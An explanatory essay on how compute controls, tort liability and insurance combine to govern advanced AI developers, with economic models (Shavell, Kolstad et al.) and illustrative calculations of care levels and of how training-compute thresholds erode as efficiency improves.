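# Compute Controls, Liability and Insurance for Advanced AI: How They Work Together and Where the Combination Fails

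## Compute controls, liability and insurance explained

Compute controls, civil liability and insurance can make developers of advanced AI take account of the harm their systems might do. Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Compute controls are rules about who may buy, rent or use large amounts of it, and on what terms. Civil liability is a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened. For injuries to strangers, courts enforce this duty mainly through tort law, which lets injured people sue without having a contract with whoever injured them. Insurance is a contract in which another company agrees, for a fee, to pay part of what the developer owes.

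Lawyers sort these instruments by their timing. Ex ante controls, such as licences, safety standards and limits on computing power, apply before any harm occurs. Ex post liability applies afterwards. The division is rough, because a company that expects lawsuits behaves differently today. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, treat tort liability as partly preventive for that reason, and they expect an effective regime to need both ex ante controls and ex post liability. People disagree about how much of each is needed and whether the two interfere with each other.

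### From chip order to insurance claim

A company that wants to train a frontier model, a general-purpose model about as capable as any that exists, needs thousands of specialised AI chips working together. Nvidia designs most of these chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, and TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces. Export controls apply to the sale of the chips. The United States uses them to restrict shipments to certain countries, above all China.

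Most AI developers rent chips from a cloud provider instead of buying them. Outside China, the provider is usually Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. A rule can require the provider to check who the customer is and to tell the government about very large orders.

Next, the company trains the model on enormous quantities of data. Training takes more computation than any other part of development. Regulators measure this computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that the chips perform. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. Depending on the law, the company may have to notify the government or hand over its safety test results. Under a licensing scheme, it could not start such a training run without permission.

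Compute controls become much less effective once the company releases the model, because running one copy takes far less hardware than training did. If someone steals the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) or the company publishes them, copies can spread to machines that no regulator monitors.

Suppose a criminal uses the model to write a computer worm that destroys a hospital group's records. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives a similar worm as an example of harm for which a developer could plausibly be liable, though in that example the developer released its model without carefully evaluating it for misuse. The hospitals will struggle to find the criminal or collect damages from him, so they sue the developer. Compute rules may still help. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry,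 Heim and colleagues, 2024) suggests that if investigators can trace an output to a particular model, the cloud provider could help them shut the system down and find out who deployed it.

If the court sides with the hospitals, the developer owes damages and sends the claim to its insurer. If the policy covers this kind of loss, the insurer pays up to the policy's limit. The insurer had also decided, much earlier, what to charge the developer and which precautions to require.

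### Why computing power is the handle

People combine data, algorithms and compute to make an AI model. Data and algorithms are information, so once someone publishes them, anyone can copy them at almost no cost. The chips that provide compute are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues base their case for regulating AI through chips on four properties.

Large concentrations of compute are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling and networking, and some of the buildings that house such clusters are visible from space. An inspector who finds the building still can't tell from that what the chips are computing. Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can refuse to let others use it, and a chip running one customer's job can't run another's at the same time. It is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips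 and look up how many operations each performs per second. Its supply is concentrated too. Curl and Rozenshtein put Nvidia's share of AI chip design at 80 to 95 per cent, TSMC's share of advanced chip production at about 90 per cent and ASML's share of the most advanced lithography machines at 100 per cent, so a government that can influence a few firms can influence nearly everyone who buys from them.

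Compute controls also have a narrow target. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022. A rule aimed at these chips need not cover phones, laptops or games consoles.

Two training-compute thresholds dominate the debate. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a rule that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes as a proxy for capability. The American threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used it to trigger reporting to the government, and it remains the usual American reference point even though President Trump repealed the order in January 2025. Sastry and colleagues calculated in early 2024 that renting the cloud compute for a run of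 that size would cost at least $100 million. Neither number measures danger directly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that a threshold imposes a sharp cutoff on risks that mostly vary continuously. The compute needed for a given ability also falls as algorithms improve.

Thresholds only determine who has duties. The lightest duty is reporting, under which a developer discloses a large training run or the owner of a large cluster discloses its location and capacity. The US federal reporting requirement ended when Executive Order 14110 was revoked. Know-your-customer rules require cloud providers to verify who is renting their computing power, with foreign customers the main concern. The United States has been trying to impose such rules since a 2021 executive order, and in March 2026 Curl and Rozenshtein described their status as "in flux". They said the same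 of chip export controls, which the United States introduced in October 2022 and has revised several times since.

Licences go further by requiring developers to get permission before training. No such regime exists for large training runs, and Curl and Rozenshtein class the idea as speculative. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that governments draw developers in by making access to the newest chips, which are scarce, conditional on joining the scheme. Only developers that accept oversight could then train potentially risky frontier systems. A cap limits how much compute a user can bring together. Cloud providers could enforce one in software, or manufacturers could build one into the hardware by limiting how chips connect to each other.

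All these tools act well before any harm occurs. The same chip can be used for drug discovery or weapons design, so restricting chips affects both. Sastry and colleagues are broadly sympathetic to compute governance but concede that it is "often a blunt tool", and they would target it at harms too large for anyone to compensate for afterwards.

### What the victims must prove, and what they can collect

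Under negligence, the general rule in American tort law, the hospitals in the earlier example win only if the developer failed to take reasonable care. A court would consider expert opinion and the precautions other companies in the industry take, and would often treat a breach of a relevant safety statute as strong evidence of carelessness. Under strict liability, the developer pays for harm it caused even if it took all due care. American courts apply one form of strict liability to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in populated areas. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI development could conceivably join the list, but courts are slow to add to it. Separate rules cover defective products, and few courts have yet decided whether software on its own counts as a product.

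Even under strict liability, the hospitals must prove that something the developer did led, through the model and the criminal, to the loss of their records. This can be difficult because the victim of a cyberattack may never learn that AI was involved. Under the doctrine of foreseeability, defendants usually do not have to pay for harm they could not have anticipated, and courts tend to treat unforeseeable misuse by a third party as breaking the chain of causation. This defence looks weaker for AI companies than for most defendants, since many of them have publicly acknowledged that serious misuse is possible.

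A developer that complied with every applicable regulation can cite this in court, but by default it is only evidence of reasonable care. A legislature can change the default by enacting a compliance defence, which removes or reduces liability for developers that meet the regulatory standard, or a safe harbour, which exempts companies from a stricter liability rule if they meet certain conditions. Weil and Arnold (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warn against granting broad protection in return for light duties such as disclosure, because companies would then have much less reason to take precautions that the rules did not specify.

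If the hospitals win, they receive compensatory damages, which cover their loss. In some cases a court adds punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter.

Weil and Arnold favour this slow procedure because courts have more information than regulators. A court decides on a full factual record and awards damages that grow with the harm, whereas a regulator has to identify the right precautions in advance, in a field that has hardly any best practice yet. Ex ante rules also impose costs even if the feared harm never occurs. But Curl and Rozenshtein note that victims carry the loss until the legal process ends, and some cannot afford to start it.

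A harder limit is that no company can pay more than it has. A defendant that cannot pay the full damages is called judgment-proof, and this limit can weaken a developer's incentive to prevent accidents. For example, a hypothetical developer has assets of $2 billion, and its new model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 billion of harm. A precaution costing $50 million would remove that risk entirely. The expected harm is 1 per cent of $10 billion, or $100 million, so for society the precaution is worth twice its cost. But the developer can lose at most $2 billion, so its own expected loss is only $20 million. If it considers only its own money, it will skip the precaution. Its calculation would be the same if the possible harm were $100 billion.

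In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, Weil applies the point to an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, so the developer has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm could get. Uninsurable risks are harms too large for courts to collect damages or for insurers to cover. To address them, Weil proposes punitive damages after a near miss, in which a developer causes a smaller harm that it can pay for, through conduct that could have caused an uninsurable one.

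### What the insurer adds

The premium is the price of an insurance policy. The policy limit is the most the insurer will pay, and the deductible is the first part of any loss, which the policyholder pays. Exclusions are the kinds of loss the policy does not cover. Insurers also buy insurance for themselves, called reinsurance, so that one very large claim does not bankrupt them.

Suppose the law requires the developer with $2 billion in the earlier example to carry $6 billion of liability cover. If the insurer charges exactly the payout it expects, cover without the precaution costs $60 million. The developer also faces an expected loss of $20 million from its own $2 billion, which is still exposed to harm above the limit. Skipping the precaution therefore costs $80 million, compared with $50 million for taking it, so the developer takes it. With only $2 billion of cover, skipping the precaution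 would cost $40 million, and the developer would skip it. In this example, assets and cover together must exceed $5 billion for the precaution to be worth taking.

The arithmetic works only if the insurer can tell whether the developer took the precaution and sets the premium accordingly. If careful and careless developers pay the same premium, insurance makes things worse, because an accident would cost a developer with $10 billion of cover nothing. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. Trout (2025) observes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that the danger grows with the policy limit. Insurers can respond with deductibles, premiums matched to the individual client, monitoring, conditions on cover or a refusal to insure. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks insurers could have a considerable effect on frontier developers,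 but only with a carefully designed insurance mandate.

Insurers do not always use these tools. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, the cyber insurance market took roughly 20 years to mature, and even then insurers lacked the means of verification they needed to control the risk as well as price it.

Insurance also depends on liability. As Weil and Arnold point out, a company that does not expect to pay for harm to others has no reason to insure against paying. If a law forces it to buy cover anyway, the premiums will not reflect the risk.

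### The layering claim and its rivals

The case for using all three instruments together runs as follows:

1. Compute controls act before harm occurs, so they can address harms that no one could pay for afterwards. They are blunt, because a rule about chips or training runs cannot separate good uses from bad ones.
2. Liability depends on what actually happened, so courts can fit it to the conduct and to the size of the loss. It comes late, and it stops at the defendant's assets.
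3. Insurance turns part of that late and uncertain cost into a premium due now, and it puts more money within the victims' reach, up to the policy limit.
4. Each instrument therefore covers a gap that the others leave, and governments should layer them.

Premise 3 depends on how insurers behave in practice. The step to 4 is also less secure than it looks, because instruments with different weaknesses can still fail on the same harm. For example, a specialised biological model may fall far below a general compute threshold, and the damage from an epidemic it helped start could exceed any developer's assets and any policy limit.

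Supporters of layering also disagree about which layer should be the main one. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation if they had to pick one, and give tort law an "important, albeit subsidiary, role". Weil and Arnold find the case for liability particularly strong for extreme risks, where nobody yet knows enough to write good detailed rules.

One rival claim is that liability and compliance rules are insufficient even together. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that AI makes causation and negligence harder for claimants to prove, and that even sophisticated compliance rules cannot reliably anticipate harms that emerge only once people use a system. Weil (2024), in *The Limits of Liability*, accepts that many governments are immune from liability suits and that officials respond more to political than to economic incentives, so liability would be a weak tool if a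 government nationalised the leading laboratories. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, draw on the experience of cyber insurance to question whether making developers pay for harm is the best route to safety.

The opposite complaint is that the two layers together are excessive, and both complaints could be true at once. A developer would pay for compliance in advance and for premiums and lawsuits later. Van der Merwe and colleagues take seriously the worry that this would burden innovation, especially since AI also benefits people who never pay the developer. A company that pays for all the harm it causes but collects only part of the benefit may hold back work that society would want.

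*Insurability and Liability for AI Caused Harms*, published in the American Law Institute's *ALI Adviser*, identifies duplicate insurance as a further cost. Many victims already have their own cover, such as health insurance. If strict liability became very broad, consumers would pay for protection against the same injury twice, once in their own premiums and again in the prices of products whose makers had insured against their claims. Broad strict liability could then prevent some accidents and still leave people worse off, if the added safety was worth less than the added insurance cost.

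## The economic case for using regulation and liability together

Economists have generally treated safety regulation and liability as substitutes, as Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson observed in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1990). The usual advice was to use whichever cost less to administer, such as lawsuits for trees felled onto a neighbour's property and rules for air pollution. Governments often use both anyway. A 1987 version of the paper cites American drug makers, which must test a drug before selling it and still face strict liability for the injuries it causes.

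Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, modeled when it makes sense to use regulation and liability together. The model supports combining them under fairly general conditions, but liability adds nothing to regulation if companies can pay for too little of the harm they cause or are sued for it too rarely.

### Four considerations

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) argues that the choice between liability and regulation depends on whether private parties or regulators know more about the risk, whether the party responsible could pay for the harm, how likely that party is to escape a lawsuit, and how much each approach costs to administer.

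Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company, so it works best when the company knows more about the risk than the government does. A regulator knows nothing about the danger from a particular tree in someone's backyard, but it may know more than a company about a suspected carcinogen, because assessing that risk requires epidemiologists.

Regulation works better than liability when a company could cause more harm than it can pay for, as with a dam collapse or a hotel fire. It also works better when companies are likely to avoid being sued. Victims may be unable to trace the harm to its source, the harm may appear only decades later, or it may be spread so thinly that no single victim would find a lawsuit worthwhile.

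Administrative cost favours liability. Courts have work to do only after an accident, whereas inspectors must also check companies that never hurt anyone.

For advanced AI, these considerations conflict. Developers probably know more about their own systems than any regulator does, which favours liability. But developers may be unable to pay for all the harm they cause, and the harm may be hard to trace to them, which favours regulation.

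### How the model works

Shavell set out the mathematics in a 1983 working paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, and published it the next year as *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*. In the model, a company spends x on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, but each extra dollar reduces it by less than the one before. An accident causes harm h, which differs between companies. Each company knows its own h, but the regulator knows only how h is distributed across companies.

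A company's first-best level of care minimises the total cost to society, x + p(x)·h, which is the cost of care plus the expected harm. At that level, the last dollar spent on care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm, so more dangerous companies should spend more.

Under liability, a company that causes harm faces suit with probability q and can pay no more than its assets, y. It minimises its own expected cost:

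x + p(x)·q·min{h, y}

The term min{h, y} is the smaller of the harm and the company's assets. A company with $100 billion of possible harm, $20 billion of assets and a 50 per cent chance of facing suit takes as much care as if it could cause only $10 billion of harm and would certainly pay for it. Under Shavell's Proposition 1, a company takes less than first-best care unless suit is certain and its assets cover the harm. Its care still rises with the harm it might cause, up to the point where harm equals assets. Shavell assumes strict liability here, but he notes that a negligence rule would not change the general character of his results.

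A regulator that cannot observe each company's h must set one standard of care, s, for all of them. Under Proposition 2, the best single standard equals first-best care for a company with average h. Safer companies then spend too much on care, and more dangerous ones spend too little.

Under Proposition 3, regulation works better than liability if the probability that a company is sued for harm it causes (q) is low enough, if the company's assets (y) are small enough, or if companies are similar enough that one standard suits them all. Otherwise, liability works better.

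When the government uses both regulation and liability, each company takes the level of care the standard requires or the level liability would induce, whichever is higher. Under Proposition 4, if liability is strong enough to push the more dangerous companies above the standard, the regulator can lower it, because the change affects only the safer companies, which were spending too much on care. The best joint standard is then below the best stand-alone standard, though still above the socially optimal level of care for the safest company. If liability is too weak to push any company above the stand-alone standard, the regulator may have no reason to lower it, and in the weakest cases leaves it unchanged.

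Proposition 5 follows:

- If q or y is low enough, regulation alone is best, and adding liability changes nothing.
- If companies escape only a moderate part of the bill, using both is best.
- If every victim sues and every company can pay in full, liability alone is best, because each company already takes first-best care.

### A worked example

These numbers illustrate the model and are not estimates for real companies. Three equally common kinds of developer could cause $10 billion, $50 billion and $100 billion of harm respectively. A developer that spends x million dollars on care has an accident with probability p(x) = 0.02e^(-x/100). This probability is 2 per cent when the developer spends nothing, and it halves with every additional $69.3 million.

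First-best care, in millions of dollars, is 100·ln(0.0002·h), where h is the harm in millions of dollars. Under regulation alone, the regulator sets the standard at $236.7 million, which is first-best care for the average harm of $53.3 billion. In the liability cases below, the chance of suit is 50 per cent. Social cost is care plus expected harm, averaged over the three developers.

| Rule (all figures in $ million) | Care, $10bn developer | Care, $50bn developer | Care, $100bn developer | Average social cost |
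|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-best | 69.3 | 230.3 | 299.6 | 299.7 |
| Regulation alone | 236.7 | 236.7 | 236.7 | 336.7 |
| Liability alone, assets of $100bn | 0 | 160.9 | 230.3 | 330.4 |
| Both, assets of $100bn | 69.3 | 160.9 | 230.3 | 320.2 |
| Liability alone, assets of $20bn | 0 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 612.9 |
| Both, assets of $20bn | 236.7 | 236.7 | 236.7 | 336.7 |

If each developer has $100 billion of assets, liability alone beats regulation alone by a small margin, even though the safest developer spends nothing on care. That developer expects to pay for only half the harm it causes, so no precaution is worth its cost to the developer. Adding a standard of $69.3 million makes it spend on care without binding the other two developers, and lowers the average social cost to $320.2 million. Raising the standard to $179.2 million would also bind the middle developer, but the average social cost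 would be $329.5 million because the safest developer would spend far too much on care.

In this example, the joint standard equals first-best care for the safest developer, whereas Proposition 4 puts it above that level. The results differ because Shavell assumes a continuous range of companies, so any standard that binds the safest one also binds others that are slightly more dangerous. This example has only three developers, and neither of the other two is only slightly more dangerous than the safest.

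If developers have $20 billion of assets, liability barely affects the two more dangerous ones. The regulator does best by going back to requiring $236.7 million, which is more than liability would lead any developer to spend, so using regulation and liability together costs exactly as much as regulation alone.

If the chance of suit stays at 50 per cent, liability improves on regulation alone only when each developer can pay more than about $70 billion. If each developer's assets stay at $100 billion, adding liability to regulation helps when the chance of suit is above about 41 per cent, while liability alone beats regulation alone only above about 46 per cent. Liability can therefore be worth adding to regulation even where it would be the worse choice on its own.

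Shavell gives a numerical example in which harm is spread evenly between $10,000 and $100,000. When regulation is used alone, the best standard requires $86.12 of care. When it is combined with liability, the best standard depends on companies' assets and their chance of being sued. With assets of $80,000 and a 90 per cent chance of suit, the standard is $70 and binds only companies that would cause less than about $13,000 of harm. With assets of $70,000 and a 65 per cent chance, it rises to $76. With assets of $60,000 and a 50 per cent chance, it returns to $86.12, and adding liability offers no advantage. Liability can therefore become redundant even when companies could pay for 60 per cent of the worst possible accident.

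Shavell also considers companies that misjudge the risk. In this extension, only the company knows one part of the harm, and only the regulator knows the other, which is the same for every company. The regulator's part can be $0, $10,000 or $20,000, and companies expect $10,000 on average. When it is $20,000, companies take too little care and the best joint standard rises from $70 to $81. When it is $0, they are already too cautious and the best joint standard is zero. The regulator's private information can therefore justify regulation, but only if it shows that harm is greater than companies expect.

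### When nobody knows what a court will demand

Shavell's argument depends on companies not paying for all the harm they cause. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson find a reason to use regulation and liability together even when every company can pay and every victim sues. Their reason applies to negligence and depends on companies not knowing in advance how much care a court will require.

Let C(x) be the cost of taking a level of care x, A(x) the expected harm, and R(x) the probability that a court will demand more care than x. The company minimises C(x) + A(x)·R(x). Extra care reduces both the expected harm and the probability that the company will be found negligent, but the company counts a reduction in harm only in proportion to that probability.

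Uncertainty about what courts will demand can lead a company to spend too much or too little on precautions. If the company is fairly sure of the standard, a little extra spending makes it almost safe from liability, so it spends more than is socially optimal. If it has very little idea, extra spending hardly changes its chances in court, so it spends too little. Kolstad and colleagues cite genetic engineering as an area where this uncertainty is great and car accidents as one where it is small. They also find that companies take too little care when additional precautions are expensive, or when companies expect courts to be much too lenient.

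In the constructed example, suppose that the developer with $50 billion of possible harm can pay and is certain to be sued. Its first-best care is $230.3 million. Suppose also that its beliefs about the legal standard follow a bell curve centred on that figure. It spends about $252 million if the standard deviation is $20 million, and about $210 million if it is $150 million. The developer takes too much care until the standard deviation reaches about $80 million, and too little beyond that.

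A regulatory minimum can correct the shortfall even if it is well below what the developer already spends. Kolstad and colleagues assume that a company facing a minimum s rules out any legal standard below s and scales up the probability of every higher standard in proportion. In the $150 million case, a minimum of about $121 million is enough to raise the developer's care from $210 million to the first-best $230.3 million. The developer would have spent more than the minimum anyway, but it now spends more because it no longer expects that a court might be very lenient. The best minimum is therefore below first-best care when the government uses both regulation and liability. If the developer is already too careful, as in the $20 million case, a minimum that changes its beliefs moves its care further above the first-best level.

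The result depends on how companies interpret the regulatory minimum. A developer might take it as a sign of what courts will accept and spend less. Kolstad and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions about using regulation and liability together depend on what they assume companies believe.

The original proofs also contained a gap. In a comment on *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) point out that A(x) is the average harm over all circumstances, but a company pays only when a court finds it negligent. In the model, the circumstances that determine the size of the harm also determine how much care the court demands, so the harm in the cases a company loses may differ from the average. Ewerhart and Schmitz restore the proofs by assuming that courts award the damages a company could have expected in advance, instead of the actual loss,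 and that the probability of an accident does not depend on the circumstances that shape the court's view. They consider both assumptions mild.

These assumptions look less mild for AI. American courts normally base compensatory damages on the actual loss, and an unexpected disaster could both increase the damages and lead a court to conclude that the developer should have done more. The formula may therefore not hold for AI, though the general idea that uncertainty distorts care still does.

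### When damages do not cover the loss

Money cannot fully compensate someone for death or serious injury. In *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation*, D'Antoni and Tabbach (2019) study such harms when potential victims can also affect their own exposure to the risk. They find that negligence liability alone is inefficient, and that the best policy may add a regulatory standard set below the negligence standard. In their account, regulation can improve liability because it may allow courts to apply a higher and more efficient negligence standard.

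A regulatory minimum below the courts' standard of care can lead a developer to meet that standard. The constructed example illustrates this in simplified form, ignoring what victims do. Suppose courts require the developer with $50 billion of possible harm to spend the first-best $230.3 million on care, but damages cover only 30 per cent of the loss. If the developer ignores the standard, its best choice is to spend $109.9 million on care and accept $100 million of expected damages. The total of $209.9 million is less than the cost of meeting the standard, so the developer chooses to be negligent. Now suppose a regulator requires at least $182 million of care. Negligence would then cost the developer slightly more than $230.3 million in total, so it meets the courts' standard.

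D'Antoni and Tabbach say their result fits two existing legal doctrines. Under the first, negligence per se, breaking a safety rule counts as negligence. Under the second, a company that obeyed the rule can still be liable, which makes sense if the rule is only a minimum. A full compliance defence would make that minimum the most courts could require.

### Galle and Logue on paying before or after the harm

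In all these models, the advance rule is a required level of care, but a government can also tax risk in advance. *In Praise of Ex Ante Regulation* (Galle, 2015) argues that scholars have been too quick to conclude that liability is better because governments know more after harm has happened. It covers taxes and penalties in general, with examples from banking and obesity.

Galle's first complaint, a familiar one, is that limited liability lets companies escape large penalties. A tax avoids this because the government collects it in advance and scales it to the probability of harm. In the worked example, a developer that has taken first-best care still imposes $100 million of expected harm on others. It could pay a $100 million tax even if it could never pay $100 billion in damages.

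Companies that could pay damages may still ignore the threat of liability. According to The Regulatory Review's summary of the paper, Galle argues that managers discount penalties that might come after they have left the company. He also thinks that companies can lobby to have penalties reduced once the harm has occurred. Shavell's model leaves out both problems because it treats the company as a single decision-maker that expects courts to apply the rules as written.

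A tax requires the government to estimate each company's risk beforehand, but Galle argues that rough categories are enough. Accounts of his simulations differ somewhat. The Regulatory Review reports that sorting companies accurately into two or three groups can remove up to 90 per cent of the inefficiency, whereas Kyle Logue, a law professor at the University of Michigan, reports that using three tax rates instead of one cut the loss by three quarters.

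Logue's *In Praise of (Some) Ex Post Regulation* (*Vanderbilt Law Review* online companion, 2016) accepts much of this but argues that mandatory liability insurance can do the same job. Insurers already group customers by risk and charge each group accordingly. They collect premiums in advance, so even a manager who plans to leave soon has to pay for the risk now. Competition gives insurers a reason to price risk accurately, and they have claims data that governments usually lack. To counter the lobbying problem, Logue suggests permanent compensation schemes that pay out automatically, such as workers' compensation.

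The insurance has to be compulsory, because companies with few assets would not buy enough of it. But a mandate also lets insurers decide who may operate, because a company that no insurer will cover has to stop. Logue doubts that governments would always accept this. Most American states, for example, have special pools to insure drivers whom private insurers reject.

Galle doubts that insurers would make managers care about distant losses, because banks that lend to risky companies do little to restrain those companies' risk-taking. Logue answers that liability insurers are concerned almost entirely with lawsuits, while lenders have many other concerns. He concedes that insurers care more about profit than safety, and that they may underinvest in research on reducing risk because their competitors would also benefit from it. He would keep government regulation wherever officials know more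 than even the largest companies.

In Shavell's model, compulsory insurance increases y, the amount a developer can pay in damages. If premiums exactly reflected each developer's level of care, developers with $20 billion of assets and $80 billion of cover would behave like developers with $100 billion of assets, and adding liability to regulation would reduce the average social cost from $336.7 million to $320.2 million. A mandate for $30 billion of cover would achieve nothing in this example, because assets and cover would total $50 billion, less than the $70 billion needed for liability to have an effect.

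### Does the model fit AI?

Shavell assumes that a company knows how much harm it could cause, which is a strong assumption for a developer whose model may acquire abilities that nobody tested for. As Logue notes, liability requires more foresight from the company than regulation does, because the company must predict the consequences of its actions before a court measures them. Shavell's extension helps if the government has information the company lacks, for instance from intelligence about how criminals use AI. Combining regulation with liability does not supply information that both the company and the government lack.

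The model also requires a monetary value for the harm. Suppose that the most dangerous developer in the example could cause $1 trillion of harm, but everyone puts the figure at $100 billion. The developer then spends $299.6 million on care when it should spend $529.8 million, and the remaining expected harm is $1 billion instead of $100 million. For human extinction, there may be no defensible figure. As the harm h grows without limit, first-best care does too, and the model is no longer a useful guide.

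Shavell's measure of social cost leaves out the benefits of the activity. He compares the cost of care with the harm it prevents, so his results don't show whether a rule would stop a developer from building something valuable.

Compute thresholds are also hard to fit into Shavell's model, because his s is an amount of care and a developer above a threshold may be careful or careless. A threshold works more like Galle's categories, because it sorts developers by the harm they might cause. The regulator can then set a standard for each group. If the sorting is accurate, the potential harm h varies less within each group, which, by Proposition 3, strengthens the case for regulation.

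Extending the constructed example shows how much depends on how developers are sorted. Suppose a threshold separates the $10 billion developer from the two that are more dangerous. Developers below the threshold have no duties, and those above it must spend $270.8 million on care, the best single standard for the pair. The average social cost is $313.9 million, lower than the $320.2 million that liability and a uniform standard achieved together. Adding liability, again with $100 billion of assets and a 50 per cent chance of suit, changes nothing, because it would not lead any developer to spend more than the threshold rule requires.

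Suppose the threshold sorts developers badly. The developer that could cause $100 billion of harm trains a small, specialised model and falls below the threshold, while the one that could cause $10 billion trains a large, fairly harmless model and falls above it. Without liability, the more dangerous developer spends nothing on care, and the average social cost rises to $873.9 million, much higher than under a single standard for everyone. Liability is extremely valuable in this case because it reaches the developer that the regulator overlooked. If that developer has $100 billion of assets, liability leads it to spend $230.3 million on care, and the average social cost falls to $350.6 million.

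This correction works only if the overlooked developer can pay. With $20 billion of assets, the average social cost is still $563.6 million. With $10 billion or less, liability has no effect on how much care the dangerous developer takes. Shavell assumes that every company has the same assets, but real developers range from some of the world's richest companies to start-ups, and a start-up could afford to train a small specialised model.

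## What compute controls can prevent and what they miss

Compute controls work before anyone is hurt, even on a start-up that could never pay damages. If the government refuses the start-up a licence, or requires cloud providers to turn down its order for computing power, it cannot train the model.

Compute controls can also reach developers that courts cannot. A California hospital that wins a judgment against a foreign laboratory may never collect it, and many governments are immune from such lawsuits. But a foreign laboratory still needs chips, and the best ones depend on Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. This leverage can shrink because, as Sastry and colleagues warn, controls give buyers a reason to divert chips, evade the rules or develop a separate supply chain. Governments may also choose not to use their leverage. In May 2025, the Trump administration rescinded a Biden-era rule that capped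 chip exports country by country, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

Because compute controls are blunt, Sastry and colleagues would reserve them for harms too large to compensate. If a faulty model could cause $50 million of damage and its developer could pay, society can wait to see whether the harm occurs, but waiting is too dangerous when the harm would be an engineered epidemic. Sastry and colleagues would also leave small-scale computing alone and attach procedural safeguards to every control.

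Later research has weakened the assumption that a large training run is a good sign of where the worst harms will come from, but it has not undermined the case for keeping compute controls for those harms.

### How fast a threshold erodes

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a capability that needs C FLOP today will need C/g^t in t years. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. If efficiency triples each year, the same capability will need 10^26/9, or about 1.1×10^25 FLOP, two years later, which is far below the American threshold of 10^26. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, it will need 10^26/36, or about 2.8×10^24 FLOP, which is also below the European threshold of 10^25.

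Nobody knows precisely how fast AI models are becoming more efficient. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate, based on 231 language models, that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95 per cent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is an efficiency gain of 2.7 times a year, with a range from 1.8 to 6.3. *The Price of Progress* (2025) used the falling price of running open models and found a gain of about 3 times a year after allowing for cheaper hardware. For a similar price-based measure, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a 90 per cent interval from 1.54 to 6.75 times a year.

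The research organisation Epoch AI revisited the question in 2025 with Google DeepMind. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability. Its efficiency estimates were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. The researchers acknowledge that no single number fully captures what a model can do. The compute needed for a specific skill, such as designing pathogens, could therefore fall at a different rate from the compute needed for general ability. Historical data can also make the estimated rate too low. If the developers with the best algorithms also run the largest training runs, some of the benefit of better algorithms looks like the benefit of more compute.

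A much higher figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies catastrophic risk from AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the model that has reached each level of capability with the least training compute so far. The result depends partly on the author's subjective weights for different levels.

| Efficiency gain per year | FLOP needed after one year | FLOP needed after two years | Months until a tenfold fall |
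|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 5.6×10^25 | 3.1×10^25 | 47 |
| 2.7 times | 3.7×10^25 | 1.4×10^25 | 28 |
| 3 times | 3.3×10^25 | 1.1×10^25 | 25 |
| 6 times | 1.7×10^25 | 2.8×10^24 | 15 |
| 60 times | 1.7×10^24 | 2.8×10^22 | 7 |

The last column also shows how long a chip restriction can delay a capability. Suppose export controls hold a foreign laboratory to a tenth of the compute it needs for some capability. If its chip supply stays fixed and it learns new methods as quickly as everyone else, it reaches the capability 25 months later if the compute required falls by a factor of 3 each year, and 15 months later if it falls by a factor of 6. A delay of this length could be valuable if others used it to prepare defences, but it would not prevent the laboratory from reaching the capability permanently.

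Falling compute requirements could also let more developers afford to train the model, including many that could never pay for the damage from a disaster. A run of 10^26 FLOP cost at least $100 million in early 2024. At the same prices, the equivalent run two years later would cost about $11 million at the slower of the two rates and under $3 million at the faster.

Smaller training runs are harder to find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that a model needing 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024, if efficiency roughly tripled each year. Based on power figures from Sastry and colleagues, the power needed would have fallen from about 12.5 megawatts to 1.25, excluding cooling. To keep tracking models of the same capability, regulators would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, which would eventually conflict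 with the advice to leave small-scale computing alone.

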